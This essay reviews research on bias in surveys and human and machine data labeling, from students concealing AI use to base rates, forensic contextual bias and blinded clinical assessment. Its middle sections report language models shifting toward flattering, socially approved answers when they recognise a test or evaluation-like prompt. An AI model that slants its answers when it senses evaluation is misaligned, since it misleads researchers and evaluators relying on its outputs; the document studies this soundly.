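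Whether students admit to using AI seems to depend on whom they are telling. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students about how comfortable they were telling classmates, teaching assistants and professors about their AI use. It identifies selective disclosure, in which students tell some people and not others. A preprint summarized by Price (2026), *Everyone's using it but no one is allowed to talk about it*, likewise found that "AI shame" often leads students to hide their use, and that confusing college policies lead to routine rule-breaking. Interviews like these make it credible that students have a motive to hide AI use, but they can't show by how many percentage points this lowers survey estimates.

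Cheating with AI is a more sensitive subject than using it. Kapoor, writing for the University of California, interviewed Igor Chirikov about a survey he led of more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in spring 2024. About two-thirds said they used generative AI. The researchers asked about cheating indirectly, to make honest answers easier, and estimated that at least 9% of the users had cheated with it. The estimate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov calls the numbers conservative, partly because students had to recognize that what they did was forbidden in order to report it. Indirect questioning can't correct that error, because students who don't know they broke a rule won't report breaking it.

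In a workplace, people may overstate their AI use rather than understate it. On the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggested that employees might exaggerate when their employer wants them to adopt AI, and Imas agreed that the context matters. A survey showing higher use among office workers than among students could reflect these opposite biases as well as a real difference.

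### Whether people are franker with a machine

If people change their answers because someone might judge them, they might answer a machine interviewer more honestly. Gulati and colleagues left this question open in 2022, but Lucas and colleagues had already studied people's willingness to disclose personal information to a virtual human, an animated figure on a screen, in 2014. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the early findings. People who believed they were dealing with a computer reported less fear of disclosure and less impression management, they showed their emotions more intensely, and raters judged them more willing to disclose.

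Some researchers now recommend AI interviewers for this purpose. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, lists sensitive topics such as money and sexuality among their promising uses. Respondents are less enthusiastic. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) reports that 14 participants found it easier to disclose some things to a chatbot, six preferred a human, and 44 saw no great difference. One participant who preferred the chatbot found it less judgmental, while those who preferred a person mentioned the chatbot's lack of empathy and the risk that it would keep their data. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with an AI interviewer as with a person, though comfortable respondents can still lie. Nobody in the first round of calls reported being *more* comfortable with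 the AI, and only six people did in the second.

In their own experiment with 373 people, Alsaad and colleagues found that participants were no more willing to disclose to a chatbot than to a human doctor. Participants imagined a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Some saw the conversation on a phone screen with a human doctor, some saw the same script with a chatbot, and the rest imagined it in person. The groups did not differ significantly in how uninhibited they felt. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 in person, 4.23 with the doctor on the screen and 3.85 with the chatbot.

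The difference between the in-person group and the chatbot group is statistically clear, but those groups differ in both who is asking and whether there is a screen. Comparing the two on-screen groups isolates the effect of the machine. Their difference was 0.37, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.83, so it could be zero. Many people in the doctor group may also have doubted that he was human. They averaged 5.12 on a seven-point scale rating whether they had chatted with a machine, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92. The experiment does not support the idea that chatbots encourage disclosure, and it is only weak evidence that they discourage it, especially since nobody disclosed anything real.

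People have a stronger reason to flatter themselves when they are applying for a job. Dukanovic and Krpan (2025), in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, analyzed data from 159 job candidates and other professionals, using statistical matching instead of random assignment. They compared personality traits that a chatbot inferred with the results of standard tests. The chatbot's assessments showed less social desirability bias but predicted outcomes poorly.

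*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI interviewers more directly. The study randomly assigned 41 university students to typed interviews with either a trained person or a small AI model. The interviews were about academic help, including times when the students needed it but didn't ask. The AI asked more than twice as many questions per interview and drew out about 65% more text. Coders rated how specific the answers were, from 1 (very vague) to 5 (very specific), and found no detectable difference between the two groups, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to three-quarters of a point.

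The study did not measure frankness, and a student can describe in detail something that never happened. All 22 skipped questions came from students talking to the AI, perhaps because they found it easier to refuse a machine or just had more questions to get through. To measure honesty, researchers would need to repeat the university study by Kreuter and colleagues with an AI interviewer and check the graduates' answers against their academic records.

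### Flattering answers from simulated respondents

Some researchers use a language model to replace the respondent instead of the interviewer. They give the model a short description of a person, have it answer a survey question as that person, and repeat this for thousands of invented people. This method, called silicon sampling, is much cheaper than interviewing real people. A model has no reputation to protect, so "social desirability bias" here only means that its output leans toward socially approved answers. Training is a likely cause, because developers adjust models to avoid harmful or offensive statements that some people in a realistic sample of the public would make.

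In 2024, Salecha and colleagues made the first detailed case that language models give socially desirable answers, using personality questionnaires. When a model could infer from the questions that it was taking a personality test, its scores moved toward traits people admire, such as higher extraversion and lower neuroticism. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.2 human standard deviations, enough to take an average person to about the 88th percentile. Reversing the questions reduced the shift but did not remove it, so a habit of agreeing with every statement can't fully explain it. Stanford HAI's article about the study, *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*, compares the pattern to people's wish to be seen favorably, but a model can show the pattern without having that wish.

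Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, looked for the bias in a simulated political survey and tried to reduce it by changing the prompts. Their benchmark was the 2020 pre-election survey of the American National Election Studies, which had 5,441 respondents. They invented the same number of people, drawing each one's race, age, gender, ideology, party and three other characteristics from the real survey's distributions. They then had Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answer ten questions as each invented person.

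For nine of the questions, one end of the answer options was more socially desirable. The desirability gap for a question is

*D* = [*S*(simulated answers) − *S*(real answers)] / *Z*,

where *S* measures how far a set of answers leans toward the desirable end and *Z* is the range of the scale. *D* runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the simulated people leaned further toward the desirable answer than the real ones. One question asked whether the government should spend more, less or the same on helping people pay for health insurance. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was about 0.20, so it chose "increase" about 20 percentage points more often than the real respondents did.

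The average gap was positive for all three models: 0.224 for the small Llama, 0.117 for the large one and 0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini. The large Llama's average was low partly because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. It leaned too far toward the desirable answer on racial diversity and too far away from it on gay marriage. Its average absolute gap was 0.178.

Chapala and colleagues tried four changes. For reformulation, they replaced "what do you think" with a question about what "this respondent" would think, and on four of the ten questions they also softened the wording or made other edits. They tested the third-person wording without those edits as well. For reverse-coding, they turned a question around, for example by asking for agreement that climate change is *unrelated* to severe weather. For priming, they told the model to value logic and evidence. In the preamble, they promised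 that nobody would judge the answers and asked for sincerity, as human surveys on sensitive subjects often do.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.1, 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap before any change, ignoring signs | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Reformulation | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Third-person wording only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Reverse-coding (six questions) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
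| Priming | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Preamble | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

*Rows after the first show the change in the gap, so a minus sign is an improvement. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval across questions excludes zero. Reverse-coding has its own six-question baseline.*

Third-person wording reduced the gap by about a fifth for two of the models but did not help the large Llama. The preamble asking for sincerity made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Chapala and colleagues suggest that such a request may make the prompt look more like an evaluation, though they didn't test this. Reverse-coding failed partly because it changed the meaning of some questions. For example, a question about a man working while a woman looks after the home became one about couples who share both tasks.

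It is unclear why the third-person wording helps, since the results fit three explanations. The wording may make the prompt look less like a test, weaken the model's tendency to agree with the user, or lead the model to predict how a group would answer instead of playing a character.

The improvement only partly carried over to other surveys. With GPT-4.1-mini, reformulation both brought the answers closer to the human ones and narrowed a positive gap on the same four of eight questions in the 2020 and 2024 election surveys. Only two questions showed both improvements in all three of the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain.

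The gap is also hard to attribute to social desirability. The desirable answer on all nine questions was the more left-leaning one, so a left-leaning model would produce the same gap. The questions on drug addiction and gender roles divided left and right only weakly, which makes them a cleaner test, but GPT-4.1-mini's gap was 0.30 on the first and −0.05 on the second. The benchmark also doesn't measure people's private views. If real respondents shaded their answers toward the desirable end, a simulation that matched them perfectly would reproduce their bias.

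Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, changed the answer format instead of the wording. When a questionnaire asks for a rating of each statement, a model can rate every admirable statement highly. Okada and colleagues therefore paired statements about different traits that were about equally flattering, like "I keep my promises" and "I make friends easily", and asked which was more accurate and by how much. Across the 30 pairs, the two statements in a pair differed in desirability by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale.

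Nine models answered as each of 50 invented people with known personalities, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. Bias was measured as the average change in score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change. It was consistently large with ordinary ratings and much smaller with matched pairs. The scores from the pairs also largely preserved the intended differences between personalities.

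This measures how easily an instruction can inflate the scores, not how inflated they are without one. A model that already gives flattering answers when told to be honest can't inflate its scores as much further, so it could look less biased. The check against the known personalities can also miss inflation, because it relies on correlations, which wouldn't change if everyone's agreeableness scores rose by the same amount.

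The problem also arises when models do the labeling, as they increasingly do. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) compared tweet labels from three small open models with human labels. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others. On hate speech, Mistral wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless tweets, and Qwen 53%. Human labelers marked 67.5% of the tweets about abortion as opposed to it, but the models marked only 28% to 44% that way. Prompts that emphasized safety, told the model to act only as a labeling function, or let it reason first did not consistently fix the errors.

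A correct total can hide such errors. The human labelers and Zephyr each labeled 43% of the tweets in the hate speech test as hateful, but only because Zephyr's errors canceled out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones. The forum's staff would see an accurate count of abuse while the software hid many harmless comments.

Kotte interprets all of this as social desirability bias. In this view, a model that flags too little is avoiding an ugly label, and one that flags too much is avoiding seeming permissive. This explanation is hard to refute because it fits errors in either direction, and small models may simply misread tweets. The three models differ in both their original training data and their later adjustment, so comparing them can't identify the cause. A better test would compare one model's labels before and after its developers trained it to give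 answers that people prefer.

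## When a labeler's prior belief is an error

A labeler who doesn't care how his answers look can still mislabel a comment because of something he believed before he read it. Such a belief is a labeler preconception only if it changes the label. Someone who thinks that one party's supporters are aggressive, but marks their comments as he would anyone else's, has a prejudice but not a labeler preconception. The belief can also be about things. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the Cognitive-Biases-in-Crowdsourcing Checklist*, imagine workers judging which products match the search "paella pan". A worker with a mistaken idea of what a paella pan is may look only for features that fit that idea.

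Nothing in the definition requires the belief to be false, so it takes an argument to show that a preconception is an error.

Asking labelers what influenced them won't reveal much. *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) describes a study in which people compared four pairs of socks. They tended to prefer whichever pair was furthest to the right, but they denied that position had mattered and credited the quality of the socks. Changing the author's name on a comment and checking whether the label changes is a more reliable test.

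### Other reasons for a doubtful label

Suppose a supporter of the Orange party writes "Did your nurse write this for you?" under an elderly politician's speech, and a labeler marks the comment as abusive. If a preconception about Orange supporters caused the label, the labeler would not have marked the same joke as abusive had it come from a Blue supporter.

A labeler may mislabel a text simply because he hasn't read it. Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, mention workers who submit arbitrary labels to earn more, and others who try hard but lack the skill for the task. These errors shouldn't depend on the author's political party. But carelessness and preconception can mix, because a labeler in a hurry may glance at the author's name and label the text according to his opinion of the party.

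The instructions may also leave unclear whether jokes about a politician's age count as abuse. Labelers then have to guess, and a clearer rule should bring their labels closer together whatever they think of either party. But Gautam and Srinath warn that instructions can also prime labelers for or against something. The forum's instructions would do this if they mentioned that Orange supporters had caused most of last month's complaints.

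Anchoring is a bias toward a reference point that the task itself supplies. If the screen shows a classifier's suggestion of "abusive" next to the joke, a labeler may accept it even though he would have decided otherwise alone. Hiding the suggestion prevents this. The order of items can have a similar effect. In an example from Draws and colleagues, labelers are more likely to accept an ordinary saucepan as a paella pan after a run of unrelated products than among real paella pans.

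A careful labeler with clear instructions and no suggestion on his screen might have a stricter idea of abuse than his colleagues. He would mark the joke the same way no matter who wrote it. Some items allow several correct labels even when the choice doesn't depend on anyone's values. Gautam and Srinath cite "social media", which a labeler can parse as an adjective and a noun or as a compound of two nouns.

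### How confirmation bias works

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and use evidence in ways that favor what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) distinguishes it from deliberately building a one-sided case, as a lawyer does in court. People with confirmation bias build such a case without noticing, even for hypotheses they don't care about.

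Part of the bias lies in the search for evidence. In an experiment by Peter Wason, people had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 by proposing other triplets and hearing whether they fit. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and tried only triplets such as 8-10-12. If the rule was really "numbers increasing in size", all of these triplets fit, so the tests couldn't show that the guess was wrong. Wetherick objected that a person might choose a triplet to rule out some other guess, so the choice alone doesn't reveal his aim. Wason analyzed more data and found that some participants understood the idea of ruling out a hypothesis, but many did not. A labeler searches in the same one-sided way if he suspects an Orange supporter of abuse, scrolls through her earlier posts for insults, and stops when he finds one.

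People also weigh evidence badly once they have it. Evidence favors a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Nickerson reports that people often consider only how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. For example, a labeler may think "an abusive person would write this" without considering that a friendly person might write it almost as often.

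Beliefs can change how people see the same evidence. Darley and Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The group that believed she came from a wealthier background rated her abilities above her grade level, and the group that believed she came from a poorer one rated them below it. Rating a child's abilities from a videotape is very close to a labeling task.

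Memory adds to the problem. In research Nickerson describes, children and young adults recalled evidence as fitting their favored theory better than it had, sometimes because they misremembered the evidence and sometimes the theory. A labeler who judges a long argument from memory could make the same mistake. He could also make it when recalling a month of comments, and become more certain that Orange supporters are the abusive ones.

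### The argument from base rates

Confirmation bias distorts how a labeler weighs the evidence. But a labeler can weigh a comment fairly and still let a prior belief decide the label, and this is less obviously a mistake.

Nobody can read a comment without prior beliefs about what its words mean, so the objection to labelers' prior beliefs has to be limited to beliefs about how common abuse is among people like the comment's author. The objection is that a label should report what the comment shows, and a label that depends on such a belief misreports the comment by adding information from elsewhere.

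Even then there is a serious reply. The frequency of something in a group is its base rate, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, says that a base rate belongs in any judgment about a member of the group:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Suppose that 20% of comments by Blue supporters and 60% of comments by Orange supporters are abusive. Suppose also that jokes like the one about the nurse are twice as common among abusive comments as among harmless ones. Reading the joke then doubles the odds that the comment is abusive, whichever side its author supports.

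| | Blue author | Orange author |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 20% (odds 0.25) | 60% (odds 1.5) |
| After reading the joke | 33% (odds 0.5) | 75% (odds 3) |
| After a later user applies the base rates again | 11% (odds 0.125) | 82% (odds 4.5) |

With a cut-off at 50%, the labeler marks the joke as harmless from a Blue supporter and abusive from an Orange one. This produces fewer errors than ignoring party, although it looks like plain prejudice. Suppose each party's supporters write 1,000 comments, and such jokes make up 40% of the abusive comments and 20% of the harmless ones. Blue supporters then write 240 of these jokes, of which 80 are abusive, and Orange supporters write 320, of which 240 are abusive. A labeler who uses the base rates gets 160 of the 560 jokes wrong. One who ignores party does best by marking them all as abusive, and gets 240 wrong.

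A Bayesian can therefore say that the label should state what the comment most probably is, and that ignoring a true base rate makes the label worse. Philosophers call the general rule the principle of total evidence. *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) quotes Rudolf Carnap's defense of the principle, which is that everybody would fault a judge who disregarded relevant facts he knew.

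Despite this gain, all 80 harmless jokes by Orange supporters are now labeled "abusive", and all 80 abusive ones by Blue supporters "not abusive". The true rates of abuse for this kind of joke are 75% for Orange supporters and 33% for Blue supporters, but the cut-off exaggerates this real difference to 100% and 0%. A classifier that sees the author's party can then learn that such jokes are always abusive when they come from Orange supporters and never when they come from Blue supporters.

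The gain also depends on the base rate being right. If Orange supporters were really no more abusive than Blue ones, they would write 240 such jokes, 80 of them abusive, and a labeler who believed the 60% figure would wrongly flag the other 160. If that figure came from earlier labels by people who shared his belief, he might never discover the mistake, because checking the figure against those labels would only confirm it.

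A base rate that is correct for a whole group can still be wrong for a particular case. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) gives an invented example in which 74% of burglars have a prior conviction, compared with 1% of the population, a ratio of 74. But in the setting where one particular burglary took place, only 40% of burglars have one, which lowers the ratio to 40. An investigator who doesn't know the setting can't tell which ratio applies, and the share could be anywhere from 40% to 95%. The forum's 60% has the same weakness. It might come almost entirely from a few angry threads about an election, and mean little for a joke in a gardening thread.

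Finally, someone may use the base rate twice. In the last row of the table, a moderator receives the figure of 75%, notices that the author supports the Orange party, and adjusts for the party's 60% rate, which raises her estimate to 82%. For a Blue author, she lowers 33% to 11%. The correct figures are still 75% and 33%. Her reasoning would be sound if the label were based only on the comment, but the labeler has already used the author's party, and she can't see that he did. If he had reported that the joke doubles the odds, she could have applied the base rate once and got the right answer.

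### What fingerprint examiners should know about a case

Forensic scientists have argued over this problem for more than a century. Thompson quotes an 1894 treatise on disputed handwriting in which William Hagan said it was better for an examiner not to know which result his client wanted. Modern experiments support his concern. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early one in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their previous judgments of the same prints after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

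Thompson describes the difficulty as a paradox. An examiner can't decide whether a smudged print matches a suspect's. He then learns that the suspect has admitted touching the object, and he reports a match. Confessions are usually true, so relying on this one makes him more likely to be right. But the jury will also hear about the confession and will treat it and the match as independent evidence, although the match partly repeats the confession. Even a small increase in the rate of false matches can make a match much weaker evidence. If an examiner who knows nothing about the case declares a false match once in 10,000 comparisons, and knowing about the confession raises this to twice in 10,000, a reported match loses half its value as evidence, other things being equal.

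This seems to have happened to Josiah Sutton, a young Texan who was wrongly convicted of rape and later cleared by further testing. The victim had identified him, and a DNA analyst had reported that she could not exclude him. The analyst knew about the identification when she ran her test, and the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified.

Curley, Munro and Lages (2020) disagree. In *An inconvenient truth*, they point out that few experiments have shown that knowing the context makes examiners less accurate, rather than just changing their minds. In one review, 13 of the 21 studies that tested working practitioners had fewer than 25 practitioners. They also cite an experiment where students compared fingerprints after hearing the result of a DNA test. Hearing of a DNA match made the students more accurate when the prints matched and less accurate when they didn't. *The effects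 of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports the same pattern for faces. This supports the Bayesian's point that context that is usually right should improve an examiner's average accuracy.

Replying to Curley and colleagues, Jeff Kukucka argued in a passage quoted by Sikorski and Gebharter that an untrained person could do quite well at fingerprint analysis by copying the DNA result every time. Nobody would call that person a fingerprint expert. A labeler for the forum could work the same way. If half of the comments came from each party, he could mark every Blue comment harmless and every Orange comment abusive, and be right 70% of the time without reading any. His labels would add nothing for a user who already knew the base rates.

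The Bayesian side has a stronger case when we count the consequences of decisions. In *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, Thompson (2023) built a simple model of a legal system with one eyewitness and one fingerprint examiner per case, and varied how much similarity the examiner required before declaring a match. Relaxing the requirement from 3 to 2 units on the model's scale raised the share of guilty suspects convicted from 62% to 74%, and the share of innocent suspects convicted from 1.6% to 6.3%. Relaxing it always made a reported match weaker evidence. Yet when 90% of suspects were guilty, a lax standard gave better results overall, even with a false conviction counted as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. When only 10% were guilty, a strict standard was much better.

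This is a model, and Sikorski and Gebharter note that nobody has tested empirically how such information affects verdicts. It does show that the Bayesian gain can be real, but to get it an examiner would need a good estimate of how likely each suspect is to be guilty. Thompson doubts that examiners have one, since they hear about cases from police and prosecutors.

Sikorski and Gebharter resolve the conflict by distinguishing who draws which conclusion. A judge has to decide whether the defendant is guilty and should use all available information. An examiner follows a defined procedure and should use only what belongs in it, because the judge will combine the result with other evidence. Most labelers are in the examiner's position, because a developer or a moderator will later combine their labels with other information. If the label is the final decision, the case for using base rates is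 much stronger, though using them would still hurt the harmless Orange supporters. Labelers of public datasets can't know what later users will add, which is a good reason to leave base rates out.

Labelers can still see relevant facts about the author when these are left out. Under Thompson's definition, a fact is relevant to the examiner's task if it changes how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, or if it were false. Knowing that a print came from a curved surface is relevant because curves distort prints. A confession is irrelevant because two prints from the same finger should look alike whether or not its owner confessed. On the forum, the overall rate of abuse among Orange supporters is irrelevant by this test. If they have a running joke about nurses, though, the joke is relevant because it makes the comment more probable from someone who means no harm. Hiding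 the author's party would prevent labelers from applying either fact to the comment.

Thompson describes two ways to avoid this in the laboratory. A case manager who knows all the details can pass on only what the examiner needs, or the examiner can record a first judgment before seeing the rest. Similarly, a staff member at the forum could explain the running joke to labelers without telling them the rate of abuse. Or labelers could judge each comment first without a name and then with one, and the forum could keep both labels.

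### When there may be no true label

All of this assumes that a comment either is abusive or isn't. Some researchers who build language datasets reject that assumption for categories like offense and humor. They hold that a dataset should preserve labelers' different judgments instead of reducing them to one, a position they call perspectivism.

Their case is strong for a question like "Is this joke offensive?", because a joke can offend one reader and amuse another without either being wrong. If 40 readers in 100 take offense, the accurate record is that 40% did. A majority vote instead records the joke as "not offensive" and treats the 40 as noise, though they may be the people who understand it best. Du (2021), in *Bias Mitigation through ML pipeline in Crowd-based Knowledge Creation*, suggests that a hate speech dataset without labels from the victims of hate speech may have a worse gap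 than one that lacks a language, because victims know in depth what counts as hate. Outsiders can also err in the other direction. Gautam and Srinath cite evidence that labelers who don't know how a group talks may mistake its harmless banter for hate speech. On this view, what looks like a preconception may be knowledge that the other labelers lack, and averaging it away makes the data worse.

*Managing Bias in Human-Annotated Data* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2021) makes a related proposal to measure bias and show it to users instead of always removing it. Its example is an image search for "nurse" in which 870 of the first 1,000 results show women. The search engine could report the imbalance and let the user decide whether to even it out, since someone studying the profession would want the real proportions. A forum could likewise show its moderators that 40% of labelers found a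 joke offensive.

The moderators would still have to hide the joke or leave it up. Knowing the figure doesn't settle whether 40% is enough to hide it, or whether some readers' offense should count for more. A perspectivist can fairly answer that a majority vote involves the same choice, only less visibly, and that a forum that keeps all the labels can change its decision later without collecting them again. But telling a member that people differ doesn't explain why the moderators hid his comment.

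Perspectivism also requires a way to tell a perspective from a mistake. Suppose half of the 40 were offended only because an Orange supporter wrote the joke. Their answers are true if the question was "Does this offend you?", since who says something is part of what makes it offensive. But if the question was "Does this break the rule against insults about age?", the writer's party is irrelevant and those 20 labels are wrong. If a dataset stores the 40% without the question, or nobody checks what happens when the name changes, its users can't separate the perspectives from the mistakes.

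Some labels have a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. If two of three radiologists see a tumor in a scan, the tumor is either there or not, and a biopsy can show who was right. Their disagreement is still worth recording as a sign that the scan is hard to read. Preconceptions cause errors here just as they do in crime laboratories. A radiologist who knows that a patient smokes may report a faint shadow as a tumor, and the patient's doctor, who also knows, may then count the smoking a second time. Thompson also compares forensic work with medicine, citing a 1986 study of specialists reading ultrasound images of the heart. When they knew the patient's history, symptoms and other test results, they reported far more disease that wasn't there.

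## Evidence that preconceptions change labels

Assigning "Orange" or "Blue" to the forum's comments at random would isolate the effect of the party name, because only chance would determine which name each comment got. Comparing labelers who already hold different beliefs is easier, but they also differ in age, experience, vocabulary and other ways that could affect their labels.

### Changing only what the labeler knows

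To compare parties' policies, political scientists hire coders to read statements from election manifestos and label each one's position on an issue. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) tested whether party names affect these labels. They gave ten coders 200 statements each about immigration, attaching party names at random and leaving some statements without one.

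Coders were more likely to label a statement pro-immigration if it carried the name of the Greens. They were less likely to label it anti-immigration if it carried the name of a populist radical right party. The names of mainstream center-left and center-right parties had no detectable effect.

The result for the radical right is odd because these parties are known for opposing immigration, so coders who read a party's reputation into its statements should have chosen "anti-immigration" more often. Perhaps they expected something harsh, and an ordinary restriction seemed mild by comparison. If so, a preconception can push a label either toward or away from what the coder believes about the party, and a researcher who looks for only one effect may miss the other.

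The coders also seemed to rely on party names mainly when a statement was ambiguous, as Bayes' rule predicts. The joke about the nurse was only twice as common among abusive comments as among others, so the probability that it was abusive was 33% with a Blue author and 75% with an Orange one. For an insult 50 times as common among abusive comments, the probabilities would be 93% and 99%, and the author's party would hardly matter. A dataset full of clear cases can therefore show almost no effect of party on average, even if the labels on its difficult items depend heavily on party.

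The experiment is better evidence that names can change labels than of how much they usually do, because it used only ten coders and one political issue. If coders differ in how much they rely on names, ten is a small sample, even with two thousand coding decisions.

Medicine provides more evidence, because a doctor who scores patients' symptoms in a clinical trial is also a labeler. A blinded assessor doesn't know which treatment a patient received. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) found 24 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had scored the same outcome on the same scale. Of these, 16 trials, with 2,854 patients, had enough data to combine.

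Unblinded assessors reported a benefit from the experimental treatment that was 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors reported (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40). Hróbjartsson and colleagues also express this as an exaggeration of 68%, which implies that blinded assessors reported a benefit of about 0.34 and unblinded assessors about 0.57. The interval for the percentage runs from 14% to 230%, so the direction of the bias is much more certain than its size. In six of the 16 trials, the unblinded assessors did not report the larger benefit.

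The widest gap came from a trial of two fillers for facial wrinkles. The doctors who had treated the patients examined them in person and found an advantage of 1.57 standard deviations for the experimental filler. Investigators who saw only photographs found an advantage of 0.47. Some of that gap may be due to the use of photographs, since wrinkles can look different in person. A trial of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease allowed a cleaner comparison, because neurologists examined the patients in both the blinded and the unblinded assessments.

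Even a clean comparison can't separate an assessor's expectations from his hopes. Hróbjartsson and colleagues rated how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough measure of how much he wanted the treatment to work. This rating did not explain why the bias was larger in some trials than others, but 16 trials are too few to rule out a connection.

An earlier review, *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012), examined yes-or-no judgments. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 36%, though they misclassified a median of only 3% of patients. Misclassifying so few patients can change the result this much. Suppose that 15 of 100 treated patients and 20 of 100 untreated ones are still ill. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of illness in the first group by the odds in the second, is (15/85) / (20/80)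 = 0.71. If an unblinded assessor calls three of the ill treated patients well and three of the well untreated patients ill, the odds ratio becomes (12/88) / (23/77) = 0.46, which is 35% lower. Two sets of labels for the forum could likewise agree on 97% of comments and still lead its staff to very different conclusions about which party is more abusive.

Other researchers have compared blinded trials with separate, unblinded ones, and their results are weaker.

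| Comparison | Outcome | Unblinded relative to blinded assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients | Subjective, rating scale | Benefit larger by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Same patients | Subjective, yes or no | Odds ratio 36% lower (4% to 57%) |
| Different trials | Subjective and objective together | Odds ratio 1% higher (10% lower to 13% higher) |
| Different trials | Subjective side effects | Odds ratio 1% higher (8% lower to 11% higher) |

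The third row comes from *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, which includes objective outcomes, and this partly explains its result. An assessor who copies a number from a laboratory report has little room for bias. Trials also differ in their patients, treatments and general quality, which can hide an effect or create a false one. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, found that unblinded trials may overestimate benefits, but rated the certainty of this evidence as low. It rated the certainty as moderate for the same-patient comparisons of yes-or-no outcomes.

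The last row, from *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, is harder to dismiss because it covers 508 trials with subjective outcomes. Side effects may be a special case, since an assessor who expects a drug to work may not expect it to cause headaches, and patients often report side effects themselves. In the same study, it did matter whether patients and their care providers knew the treatment. So knowing the source of an item doesn't bias every judgment about it. The labeler must also have an expectation or a wish about what they are judging, and enough freedom to act on it.

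### Comparing labelers with different beliefs

Researchers can't randomly assign racist beliefs to people, so they measure those beliefs and check whether they correlate with certain labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five were hostile to Black people, five were harmless but contained swear words, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The participants then answered questions about their politics, values and views on race.

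The table gives some of the correlations. A minus sign means that people who held the belief more strongly gave lower ratings.

| Labeler's belief | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English posts, rated racist | Posts with swear words, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | +0.09 | None detected |
| Hate speech does harm | +0.53 | None detected | None detected |
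| Conservative politics | −0.44 | +0.08 (borderline) | +0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | None detected | +0.25 |

The relationship between racist beliefs and ratings of the anti-Black posts is strong for a study of this kind. The belief score accounts for about a third of the variation in those ratings (the square of the correlation). For posts in African American English it accounts for less than 1%, which is weak support for the statement by Sap and colleagues that people with racist beliefs are more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. Their second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, provided somewhat better evidence about politics. Conservative labelers rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

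Even the strong correlation has explanations besides a preconception that changes the label. Participants rated the posts before they answered the questions about their beliefs, so someone who had just called a racist post harmless may have adjusted his later answers to match. Social desirability could also produce the pattern, because a person who wants to seem free of prejudice will call the posts racist and deny holding racist beliefs, whatever he thinks privately. The ratings and the questionnaire may also partly measure the same thing. The writer of one post asks why there is no white history month, and a participant who resents the attention that minorities receive probably agrees with it. His low rating then expresses his opinion of the post, which is what Sap and colleagues asked for. They wanted readers' own perceptions and did not define toxicity.

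A labeler's demographic group predicts his labels less well than his beliefs do, because people in one group believe different things. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. The difference is 0.30 standard deviations, so if the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one only about 58% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts. Sap and colleagues also expected white participants to rate African American English as more offensive than Black participants did, but found no significant difference. Only 13% of the participants were Black, though, so the study could have missed a small difference.

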